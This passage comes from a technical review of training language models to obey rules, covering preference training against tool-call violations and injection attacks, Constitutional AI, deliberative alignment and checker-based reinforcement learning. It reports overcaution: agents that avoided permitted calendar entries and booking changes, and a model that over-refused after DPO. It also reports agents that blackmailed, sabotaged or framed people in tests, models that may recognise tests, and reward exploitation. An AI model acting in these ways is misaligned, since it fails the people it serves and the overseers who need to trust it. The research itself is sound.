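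| SFT, then DPO | Attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

DPO with gate-labelled pairs produced 72% fewer violating trajectories than the original model and 64% fewer than the fine-tuned checkpoint from which DPO started. DPO with compliant failures as the rejected trajectories did not improve on that checkpoint, so preference training alone does not explain the benefit. About 55% of the rejected trajectories in the any-failure control contained violations, as did 54% in the control that rejected trajectories with successful attacks, and the results of both controls fell between those of gate-labelled and compliant-failure DPO. The compliant-failure control had only 73 pairs, but in one run with 73 gate-labelled pairs, only 6.2% of trajectories contained violations after DPO.

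The benchmark's attack labels, which Yu calls an oracle, mark only runs in which the attacker achieved its goal, so they miss forbidden calls that did not complete the attack. Training on these labels therefore stopped nearly all successful attacks but left more than twice as many violating runs as training on the gate's labels.

The three gate-labelled runs ended at 9.2%, 10.7% and 11.0%. This narrow spread understates the uncertainty because the runs differed only in training seed and shared the same pairs and 23 test tasks. Yu also resampled whole user tasks, using the 230 combinations that every model finished and one seed per model. The reduction was 32.7 points relative to the original model (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 49.8), 26.6 points relative to the compliant-failure control (11.0 to 44.9) and 22.1 points relative to SFT on compliant runs (8.4 to 38.2). The advantage over the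 attack labels was 12.5 points, but its interval of 0.4 to 28.9 nearly includes zero.

Overall task success rose by about four points, but SFT had already produced that gain before DPO began. Despite the overall rise, success in travel fell from 33.3% to 16.7% in the run with the first seed, while it rose from 34.8% to 46.0% in office work and stayed at 40.0% in banking. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, success fell from 64.3% to zero, because they all needed a calendar entry and the trained agent stopped creating calendar entries even when the gate would have allowed them.

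Part of the lower violation rate therefore comes from avoiding certain tools. Yu tested this more directly in 41 situations where the agent could make either a permitted or a forbidden call with the same tool. Forbidden calls fell from 56.1% of situations to none, while permitted calls rose from 19.5% to 24.4%. All the permitted calls were payments or emails, so the agent had learned the distinction for some tools and avoided others. Some of the 41 situations had appeared in the agent's training pairs.

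The gate labels the pairs and measures the result, so its mistakes affect both. It flagged 71 successful training trajectories, and in 26 of them it had refused an action the user had requested. In one test task, it refused a calendar entry because the user wrote "add an event" and "add" was not on its list of request words. The fall in successful attacks is more independent evidence because the benchmark scores attacks without using the gate.

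The improvement carried over to new conditions. With an attack wording not used in training, the share of trajectories with violations fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. When Yu trained only on banking and travel, the share in office work fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, but task success also dropped, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, DPO lowered the agent's success rate from 40.0% to 31.7%. This failure would not be visible in the violation rate alone, because the trained agent made no booking changes in 60 simulated conversations and so broke no rules about them. Most of the rejected trajectories contained the kinds of changes that the tasks required, and the agent learned to avoid those changes.

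### Rules that resist formal statement

A program can catch a promise of a guaranteed return, but an implied recommendation is harder to define. In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) used DPO for such cases in an assistant for financial advisers. Liu first trained Qwen3-14B with SFT and with reinforcement learning that penalised any violation detected by a set of text patterns or a small classifier, then used DPO to address the wording that this checker missed.

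In one example, an adviser asked whether a client had made any large withdrawals. Before DPO, the model's answer included a withdrawal of $500,000, a suggestion that the client might be losing confidence in the market, and a recommendation to monitor her emotional state. The answer passed the checker, but compliance officers would not accept the speculation about her feelings. After DPO, the answer included only the amount and the period.

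To make the pairs, Liu sampled four to six answers to each of 2,500 sensitive queries. Two compliance officers compared the answers, and a third settled disagreements, producing 2,038 pairs in about three weeks of part-time work. The first two officers agreed 84% of the time, so even experts found the boundary unclear.

The first round of DPO made the model refuse too often, with an over-refusal rate of 8%. Liu added about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to an overcautious one, and raised β from 0.1 to 0.2 to keep the model closer to the reference model. Over-refusal fell to 1.5%. Liu made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

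The final system broke a rule in four of 500 test queries (0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2%). Liu compares this with 12% for an older system built from several separate models, so the drop also reflects a new design, SFT and reinforcement learning. Two simpler versions with reinforcement learning but no DPO had violation rates of 6.5% and 6.2%. They also used different rewards, so it remains uncertain how much of the improvement came from DPO.

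## Training on written principles

In Liu's project, compliance officers made about 2,000 judgements on wording that no program could check. Principle-based training replaces such human judgements with a model's judgements based on written rules, so developers can change the training signal by editing the rules instead of collecting new labels.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant that gives fewer harmful answers, without using human labels for harm. They called their list of principles a constitution. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the first constitution had fewer than 350 words, and Anthropic has since used the method for every Claude model.

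### Constitutional AI step by step

The process starts from a model trained only to be helpful, which therefore complies with many harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model first recommends an app. The developers then ask the model to identify ways in which this answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes a critique saying that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises the user against hacking.

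Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for critique and one for revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each round, with four rounds for each of 182,831 prompts. The first half of their method ends with SFT, in which they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and the model-written revisions from all four rounds, leaving out the drafts and critiques. They also included answers to ordinary requests in the training data to preserve helpfulness.

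The second half is preference training with a model as the labeller. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, a principle for choosing between answers, and the two answers as options A and B. Its probabilities for the two options become the label, so if it gives A three times the probability of B, the label is 75% for A. The rest follows RLHF, except that the preference model that supplies the reward learns from both these labels and human labels for helpfulness.

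Larger feedback models picked the better answer more often when they reasoned first. But they usually stated their choice in the reasoning, which pushed the probabilities they assigned to the answers close to 0 or 1. Training on these probabilities led the model to give more extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. But with too much reinforcement learning, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The preference model presumably gave such phrases high scores.

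### General and specific principles

The same steps can apply to a checkable constraint. In the calculator error described earlier, the model computed 7.095 but passed 7.1 to the calculator. Suppose 7.095 was the product of 4.73 and 1.5, and a model criticises the answer using the principle "be accurate". The criticising model has to decide what to check and how much precision the task needs. It may recalculate the product, find it correct and accept 7.1 as reasonable rounding. Or it may object only to a missing unit, and the revision then adds the unit but keeps the faulty call.

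Ball gives "verify calculator argument matches computed value" as a specific alternative. The critic then has two numbers to find and compare, and the revision has one number to replace. But this principle covers fewer errors. If the model had miscalculated the product as 7.059 and passed 7.059 to the calculator, the two numbers would match and the answer would still be wrong. A critic told to "be accurate" might notice that mistake.

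Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, found a similar trade-off for harmful conduct. They trained models on a single general principle, roughly that the assistant should do what is good for humanity. The largest models generalised from it well enough to become harmless assistants, but more detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that a model fills in the meaning of a vague principle from its training data. For "be accurate", that data includes many texts in which rounding 7.095 to 7.1 is acceptable. This may partly explain why specific principles left fewer violations than general ones in Ball's experiments.

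### Limits of a model as judge

Different models interpret even a specific principle differently. In Ball's tests, models agreed on 67% of Constitutional AI critiques, compared with 99.7% of verdicts from coded rules. People also agree more when the question is narrower. When five annotators judged 500 outputs, their agreement was 63.2% on whether an output was good medical advice. It rose to 84.7% when they judged whether the output recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to use them. When they ran a program and reported its verdict, they agreed 98.9% of the time. That last figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program with a faulty rule gives everyone the same wrong verdict.

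A more serious problem is that a model may be unable to detect its own errors. For example, if a model invents a paper title because it sounds plausible, the title will still sound plausible when the same model checks whether the paper exists. A more precise principle would not help, because the check requires searching an index of papers. A prohibited call to eval() is easier to catch because it is visible in the code.

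Bai and colleagues found that critiques from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts, and large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique. An instruction to make an answer less harmful can evidently work even when the critique is wrong. A faulty critique probably matters more in arithmetic, where the revision has to contain the right number.

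The method also has no step that checks the revisions before fine-tuning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts violate a constraint. The critic catches 60 of them, and the revisions fix all 60. It also wrongly criticises 45 of the 900 compliant drafts, and 15 of those revisions introduce a violation. The training data then contains 55 violations.

Further rounds help only if the critic can find violations it missed before. Starting from 100 violations, four rounds that each caught a random 60% of those remaining would leave about three, whereas a critic that missed the same 40 every time would leave all 40.

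Self-critique can still remove violations the model can recognise. *Reflect* (2026) has a model evaluate and revise its answers against a set of principles at run time, without training. In one test, on a GPT model that already had the principles in its prompt, these extra steps more than halved the share of answers that scored 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, which counted as violations. The average score rose by less than 0.01 because such answers were already rare.

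### Deliberative alignment

In the original Constitutional AI, the principles shape the revisions and labels, but the model does not learn their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a reasoning model the rules themselves, so that it can recall and apply them before it answers.

The developers first put the relevant rules in the prompt, and a reasoning model writes its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that is also given the rules filters the results. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn their content to reproduce that reasoning. The developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, again using a reward model that is given the rules.

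For the calculator rule, a training example might contain a maths problem, reasoning that includes the ban on rounding, and a calculator call with the exact value 7.095. After training, the model would receive only the problem. It would still have to identify that the rule applies and copy the number correctly.

OpenAI reports that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones that look suspicious. But unlike GPT-4o, o1 was also trained to reason at length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the rules.

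Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested deliberative alignment on open models. Seven reasoning models, the teachers, wrote training examples for six student models. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. The trained students also remained inconsistent. For many of the harmful prompts that a student first answered unsafely, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe.

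The unsafe answers were closer to the starting checkpoint's behaviour, as measured by the models' internal representations. When the researchers sampled eight answers and chose the one furthest from the starting checkpoint, successful attacks fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. The students had therefore learned to give safe answers, but not consistently. As with Yu's gate, the same classifier both guided the training and measured the results.

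### Evidence from tests of conduct

Most of the evidence on principle-based training comes from tests of harmful or improper conduct, such as helping with a crime or blackmailing someone. Refusing is often a good answer in these tests, whereas a maths problem needs a particular number. The improvements may therefore not be as large for arithmetic, code or citations.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's model. Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 revised conversations, then replaced the reinforcement learning stage with DPO on about 5,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss came in the second turn,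 where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28.

The trained model also sometimes ended an answer by repeating lines such as "Have a great day! :)". Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions used for fine-tuning and concluded that small models may struggle to improve themselves. But Zhang did not train a larger model on the same revisions, so the unfiltered data alone may explain the repetition. A short program could have removed the repeated emojis before training.

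Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which training examples improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike the examples. In their tests, a model acting as an agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. Both sets of examples showed good behaviour, but the second also included the reasons for it, and training on it lowered the rate to about 3%.

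A dataset even less similar to the test contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1%, while scenarios resembling the test took 85 million tokens to reach the same rate. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. In the last step of preparing this data, Claude read the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote each answer to fit it. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so nearly all the benefit depended on the rewriting.

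Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems. In a separate experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's current approach goes beyond the original Constitutional AI by also teaching the model the content of the principles. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward, which is a central risk when a checker supplies the training signal.

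### An audit of published specifications

Developers now publish rule documents much longer than the first constitution. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 audit, split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and tested seven models on each document. An auditing agent pressured the models in multi-turn conversations, and a separate search looked for failures in single answers. The auditors then checked the flagged conversations against the relevant specification.

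The violation rate for Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or from about 31 broken rules to four if each rule counts once. The rate for OpenAI's specification fell from 11.7% with GPT-4o to 3.6% with GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning. Both companies have since released newer models. The remaining failures included invented figures with false precision, irreversible actions by agents, and misleading answers from models that an operator had told to play a persona.

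These falls cannot show how well any one training method works, because successive models differ in many ways. A newer model may have better pretraining data and more reinforcement learning, and may follow all kinds of instructions better. It may also behave better because it recognises tests more often. The auditors say that they, as outsiders, cannot separate these explanations. To attribute a fall to training on the specification, a developer would have to train the same checkpoint with and without it and keep everything else the same.

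### Measurements on checkable tasks

Ball provides one of the few comparisons on tasks with right and wrong answers. A trained judge model scored arguments, mathematical proofs and code for correctness from 0 to 1.

| Training | Arguments | Proofs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DPO on human judgements | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Constitutional AI | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

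Constitutional AI scored higher than DPO on all three tasks, but by only 0.04 or 0.05. Ball gives no margin of error for these scores. The judge's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.84 to 0.87, so a gap this small could partly reflect the judge's preferences.

Training on rules about one subject can also damage performance on another. Pathmanathan and Huang tested their student models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters generated the safety reasoning for a student with 14 billion, the student's scores fell by 48% to 57%. The drop was smaller with stronger teachers. The filter checked only whether an example was safe, so it would have let through poor reasoning that reached a safe answer.

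### Whether a model can state the rules it obeys

If a model could list its rules accurately, developers could inspect them without testing thousands of outputs. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) tested whether a model can do this, using a constraint that a program can check. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version was trained with SFT on recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients. Another was trained with GRPO, which rewarded it for each banned ingredient that a recipe left out. The training text never stated the rules.

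On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists that avoided all five ingredients rose from 4% to about 90% with either SFT or GRPO. But when Agarwal asked the models which ingredients they would avoid and a traditional chef would use, the trained models named fewer of the five than the untrained model did. The average fell from 0.48 to 0.16 after SFT and to 0.07 after GRPO. The untrained model had no such rules to report, so its score does not measure self-knowledge, but the later scores show that the trained models could hardly name any of the rules they followed.

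The trained models had mostly learned to avoid the words. Before training, the model included at least one of the five banned ingredients in 93% of its answers about what a professional chef would use. This fell to 36% after SFT and 14% after GRPO, although the ban was never meant to apply to descriptions of other people's cooking. Agarwal then tried a reward that favoured mentioning the ingredients in answers about chefs and penalised it in answers about the model's own choices. The resulting model again included them in almost all its answers, and only about 3% of its own ingredient lists complied with the ban.

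Models trained on the text of their rules may follow them better. In Anthropic's experiments, models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less often. But a few explicit statements of the rules may not be enough. When Agarwal added 20 examples that named all five banned ingredients to the 900 training recipes, the model still named an average of only 0.16 ingredients, and its compliance fell from 90% to 78%.

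## Reinforcement learning with the checker as reward

Agarwal's second recipe model learned to avoid five ingredients using only a program's scores, without example recipes or written rules. RLVR works this way for any constraint that a program can check, including security rules for code and the requirement that cited papers exist.

### One GRPO step

Suppose the prompt asks for a mushroom soup recipe. The reward is 1 if the recipe contains none of the five ingredients and 0 if it contains any of them. GRPO samples a group of answers to this prompt, here eight, and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each answer then gets an advantage:

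advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The two passing recipes get (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and the six failing ones get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the passing recipes and lowers that of every token in the failing ones, in proportion to these numbers. A harmless instruction to chop an onion in a failing recipe therefore gets the same −0.58 as the butter. Over many groups, the penalty on onions mostly cancels out because onions appear in both passing and failing recipes, while butter appears only in failing ones.

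GRPO limits how far one update can go. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer, and let A be the advantage. The objective uses the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. Most versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as in RLHF. Older algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves computation, as Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) explain in *G3PO*.

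### When a group gives no signal

If all eight recipes fail, as the early queries of Verma's search agent did, or if all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal. If every dish had the 4% pass rate of Agarwal's untrained model, all eight recipes would fail in 0.96⁸ ≈ 72% of groups. With a pass rate of 25%, only about 10% of groups would give no signal, and with 50%, fewer than 1%.

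Developers can remove some of the useless prompts in advance. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon describe training an open model with 106 billion parameters. The model attempted each of their search questions eight times. It never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%, so nearly half would have contributed nothing to training. For format constraints, they dropped prompts that the model passed more than 80% of the time and those that a larger model failed in all four attempts.

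Filtering helps little if the model fails on almost every prompt, so the starting checkpoint matters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImpRIF* with constraints that the model has to work out. Such a constraint might require as many paragraphs as a triangle has sides. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with SFT on worked reasoning, with reinforcement learning, or with both in sequence. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the model met every constraint.

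| Model size | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | SFT only | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17.7% | 28.1% | 36.5% | 49.1% |
| 8 billion | 19.9% | 32.0% | 37.2% | 51.9% |
| 32 billion | 21.4% | 43.9% | 42.0% | 57.6% |

On MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, reinforcement learning alone slightly lowered all three models' scores, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning raised them by 10 to 14 points. The combination also used more training data, which may explain part of its lead.

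A model may be able to satisfy the constraints on more prompts than its average score indicates, which gives reinforcement learning more passing answers to reward. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one passing answer was over 20% higher than the share passed on a single attempt. On those extra prompts, the models could already produce a compliant answer, so training only had to make it more frequent.

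### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

The soup example used an all-or-nothing reward. Agarwal's program instead gave credit for each banned ingredient that a recipe left out. At a fifth of a point per ingredient, a recipe whose only banned ingredient is butter scores 0.8, and one with butter, garlic and sugar scores 0.4. Because these scores differ, the group gives a training signal even if every recipe breaks the ban.

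*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's normalisation discards some of this extra information. If seven recipes score 0.8 and one scores 1, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65. If seven score 0 and one scores 0.2, the advantages are the same, although the first group is nearly compliant and the second is far from compliant. If all eight recipes contain butter and no other ingredient from the list, they all score 0.8 and there is again no signal.

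Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues add a second advantage that compares each answer with a fixed standard, 2√C × (reward − 0.5), where C is the number of constraints. A recipe with only butter then gets about +1.34 whatever the other recipes contain. This restores the signal but encourages the model to repeat a recipe that breaks the ban. They combine it with more varied sampling and a cap on large advantages. With Llama-3.2-3B, the full method improved complete constraint satisfaction by up to 5.0% over plain GRPO.

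Partial credit can also leave a model stuck just short of full compliance. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* with a small programming puzzle. The program has to return "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and a separate check covers each input from 1 to 60. They trained a simple model on three pairs of numbers with five seeds each, aiming for a 90% chance of a fully correct program. None of the 15 runs reached that target within 512,000 sampled programs with an all-or-nothing reward, while seven did with partial credit.

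The failures with partial credit were clearest for the pair 3 and 11, where 33 is the only input divisible by both. After 153,600 programs, the model passed an average of 98.07% of the checks, but its chance of handling 33 correctly was 0.03%. A program that failed only one check still received 59/60 of the reward, so training did little to correct the error.

The choice between all-or-nothing reward and partial credit sometimes hardly matters on larger tasks. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts with one to five constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues' dataset. The model met every constraint on 56.4% of test prompts with the all-or-nothing reward and 57.1% with partial credit, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. But on maths problems with added format constraints, a 0.6-billion-parameter model met every constraint 41.9% of the time with the all-or-nothing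 reward and 70.5% with partial credit. At the start of training, this model solved the problem and met all the constraints in only 6.2% of cases, so the all-or-nothing reward may have left many groups without a single pass.

Chang and colleagues succeeded with an all-or-nothing reward, but their model already passed 63.8% of IFBench prompts before this stage. They also limited the checks to what an answer must contain. When they added optional requirements, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the model began to write long, repetitive answers meant to cover everything.

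### Combining several checks

The simplest way to combine checks is a weighted sum, which Pyatkin and colleagues use for prompts with several constraints. The weights determine which successes can make up for which failures. If a correct total earns 1 point and each of three format rules earns 0.4, a wrong total in perfect format scores 1.2, while a correct total that breaks all three rules scores only 1.0. Other methods don't require setting these trade-offs in advance.

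**A required minimum.** Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, let the weight change during training. Their problem is a conflict between the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request. One score, r_sys, measures compliance with the system prompt and another, r_user, measures how well the answer serves the user. The developer chooses a minimum τ for the first, and training aims to

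maximise average r_user, subject to average r_sys ≥ τ,

with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Each answer's advantage is its advantage for r_user plus λ times its advantage for r_sys. After each batch, the multiplier λ changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ − η × (average r_sys − τ)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. With τ = 0.7, η = 0.1 and an average of 0.5, λ rises by 0.02. Once the average exceeds 0.7, λ falls again and the user's request counts for relatively more.

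On test prompts where the two sets of instructions conflicted, Qwen3-8B's compliance score rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the chosen minimum, and its score for serving the user rose from 0.27 to 0.72. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.70 for compliance and 0.47 for serving the user. When Chen and colleagues rewarded that model only for compliance, it scored 0.75 and 0.22, and when they rewarded it only for serving the user, it scored 0.49 and 0.67. One of the five models, Phi-3, ended slightly below the compliance minimum, at 0.68.

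A model judge gave these scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.70 does not mean a violation rate of 30%. If the checker were a pass-or-fail program, a minimum average score of 0.95 would mean an average violation rate of at most 5%, though a hard prompt could still fail every time.

**Pareto ranking.** Yamashita and colleagues count one answer as better than another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. Suppose answer A passes checks 1 and 2, B passes only check 3, and C passes only check 1. A is better than C, but B is not comparable with either. Their method, POLPO, scores each answer as DPO does, with β log(π/π_ref), and uses the scores to assign a probability to every possible ranking. Training raises the total probability of the rankings that agree with all the known comparisons. Because B can take any position in the ranking, it drops out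 of the loss, which becomes the DPO loss for A over C.

In the FizzBuzz puzzle, all 15 runs with POLPO reached the 90% target, after about 100,000 programs on average. POLPO never ranks a program that handles 33 correctly, which is rare, below one that does not, even if the other program passes more checks in total. On the prompts with one to five constraints, POLPO raised complete satisfaction to 61.3%, compared with 57.1% for GRPO with partial credit and 27.1% before training. With five constraints per prompt, the figures were 26.2%, 20.5% and 3.7%. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so these gains are on familiar types of constraint. If each answer in a group passes a check that all the others fail, POLPO cannot rank any answer above another and gets no training signal.

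**Correctness first, preference second.** Pronesti and colleagues combine a check of the final answer with a model that scores the reasoning steps. G3PO puts all correct answers above all wrong ones and uses the reasoning score only to order answers within each set. It then replaces the rewards with evenly spaced advantages:

advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1),

where G is the number of answers in the group. A weighted sum guarantees the same priority only if correctness has more than half the weight, assuming that both scores run from 0 to 1.

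A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.1% across seven maths benchmarks when trained with G3PO, and 37.4% when trained with GRPO on correctness alone. The best of three weighted sums of correctness and the second score gave 39.5%, so the ranking helped beyond the information the second score added. These results come from one training seed.

One drawback of ranking is that wrong answers can get positive advantages. If two of eight answers are correct, the advantages are +2.00, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29 and so on down to −2.00, so two wrong answers get positive advantages, whereas GRPO would give every wrong answer −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the one with the highest reasoning score gets +2.00, and the reasoning scores alone determine the update. G3PO also depends heavily on the checker, because a correct answer that the checker rejects ranks below every answer it accepts.

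### Adding a model judge to the program

Many instructions mix constraints that a program can check with others that it can't, such as a requirement to write in a friendly style. Peng and colleagues wrote programs to check length, format and keywords, and used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to judge the rest. Each answer gets one score from the programs and one from the judge. A score is 1 if the answer meets all the constraints it covers and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two. The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

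To find out what each part of the reward contributes, they trained the same checkpoint, the SFT version of Tülu 3, with parts removed or replaced. The table gives percentage scores on IFEval, the third turn of the multilingual conversations in Multi-IF, and CFBench, a set of Chinese prompts with a wide range of constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
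| Program and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B, with the program's constraints unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Program, with the judge's constraints unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Program and Qwen2.5-72B, a judge without long reasoning | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

When the reward came from the program alone, the CFBench score fell below its starting value. About 78% of the constraints in the training data need a judge, so this reward did not cover most of them. Even on IFEval, which contains only constraints that a program can check, the score improved more when the reward included the judge.

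Using the judge for everything lowered the IFEval score by only 2.8 points. This is surprising, because in a separate test QwQ-32B was only about half as accurate as programs on length, format and keyword constraints. A model can evidently still learn a good deal from a noisy reward, as it can from noisy preference labels. The replacement judge did much worse despite having more than twice as many parameters. Peng and colleagues suggest that checking all the remaining constraints at once requires step-by-step reasoning.

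That reasoning is slow, and computing rewards took about 80% of the time in each training step with eight GPUs running the judge. The researchers then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's assessments. This judge runs on a single GPU, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

If a program can already label preference pairs, reinforcement learning needs some further advantage to be worth the resources it uses. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts, constraints and checkers. They started from two checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, one after SFT and the other after both SFT and general preference training. The scores are the percentage of prompts passed under the strict rule.

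| Starting checkpoint | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO had a lower violation rate than DPO in all four comparisons. On IFEval, its rate was 38% lower when training started from the first checkpoint and 49% lower from the second. On IFBench, it was 5% and 2% lower, differences of about ten and four prompts out of 300, which are too small to establish that GRPO did better there.

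*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) counts 29 constraint types in IFTrain, the training set that accompanies IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on those 29 types and on the types in IFEval, but not on those in IFBench, so only IFBench tests the model on constraint types it had not practised. GRPO's clear advantage is on the types it had practised.

The experiment also doesn't show why GRPO did better. The DPO pairs contained answers from five other models, whereas GRPO trained the model on its own current answers, with 16 verdicts each time a prompt was used. Yamashita and colleagues provide some evidence that the source of the answers matters. When they applied the DPO loss to Pareto comparisons among the model's own answers, the model met every constraint on 61.0% of prompts, compared with 57.1% for GRPO and almost the same as with POLPO. On MBPP,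 a set of short programming problems, the same method scored 39.7% with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, below GRPO's 42.5%. DPO's weaker result in the first experiment may therefore come from its data as much as from its loss function.

### Constraints the model has not practised

Pyatkin and colleagues' full training recipe raised the preference-trained Tülu checkpoint from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The violation rate fell by 59% on the types of constraint practised in training (IFEval) and by 26% on new types (IFBench). Among the new types, accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about individual words, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting constraints.

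Variety in the training data helped. Models did better on IFEval and IFBench after training with up to five or six constraints per prompt, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. The range of numbers used in a constraint also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

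Reasoning before the answer also seems to help with new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model to reason first, with a limit of 10,240 tokens, and it reached 54.1% on IFBench. The Tülu model, which descends from the same base model, reached 44.6% with a limit of 2,048 tokens. On IFEval, Tülu scored higher, with 92.2% against 88.2% for the base model. A checkpoint with more post-training is therefore not always a better starting point, although the two runs differed in several ways.

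*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports an IFBench score of 83.13%, the highest reported that year for this kind of training and about level with the best models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The developers trained the model in its reasoning mode for around 180 steps. They put this stage first in their reinforcement learning because it can make answers less appealing to people, and later stages repair that damage.

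Chang and colleagues give a clearer measure of what training adds, because they tested the same model before and after. Ninety training steps raised its IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%, which lowered the violation rate by 39%. The training data contained 14,000 prompts that programs could check and 13,000 conversations, some of which had requirements that needed a judge. The team searched this data for phrases copied from IFBench prompts. That search would miss constraints that work like the benchmark's but are worded differently, so the model may have already seen some of IFBench's constraint types in training.

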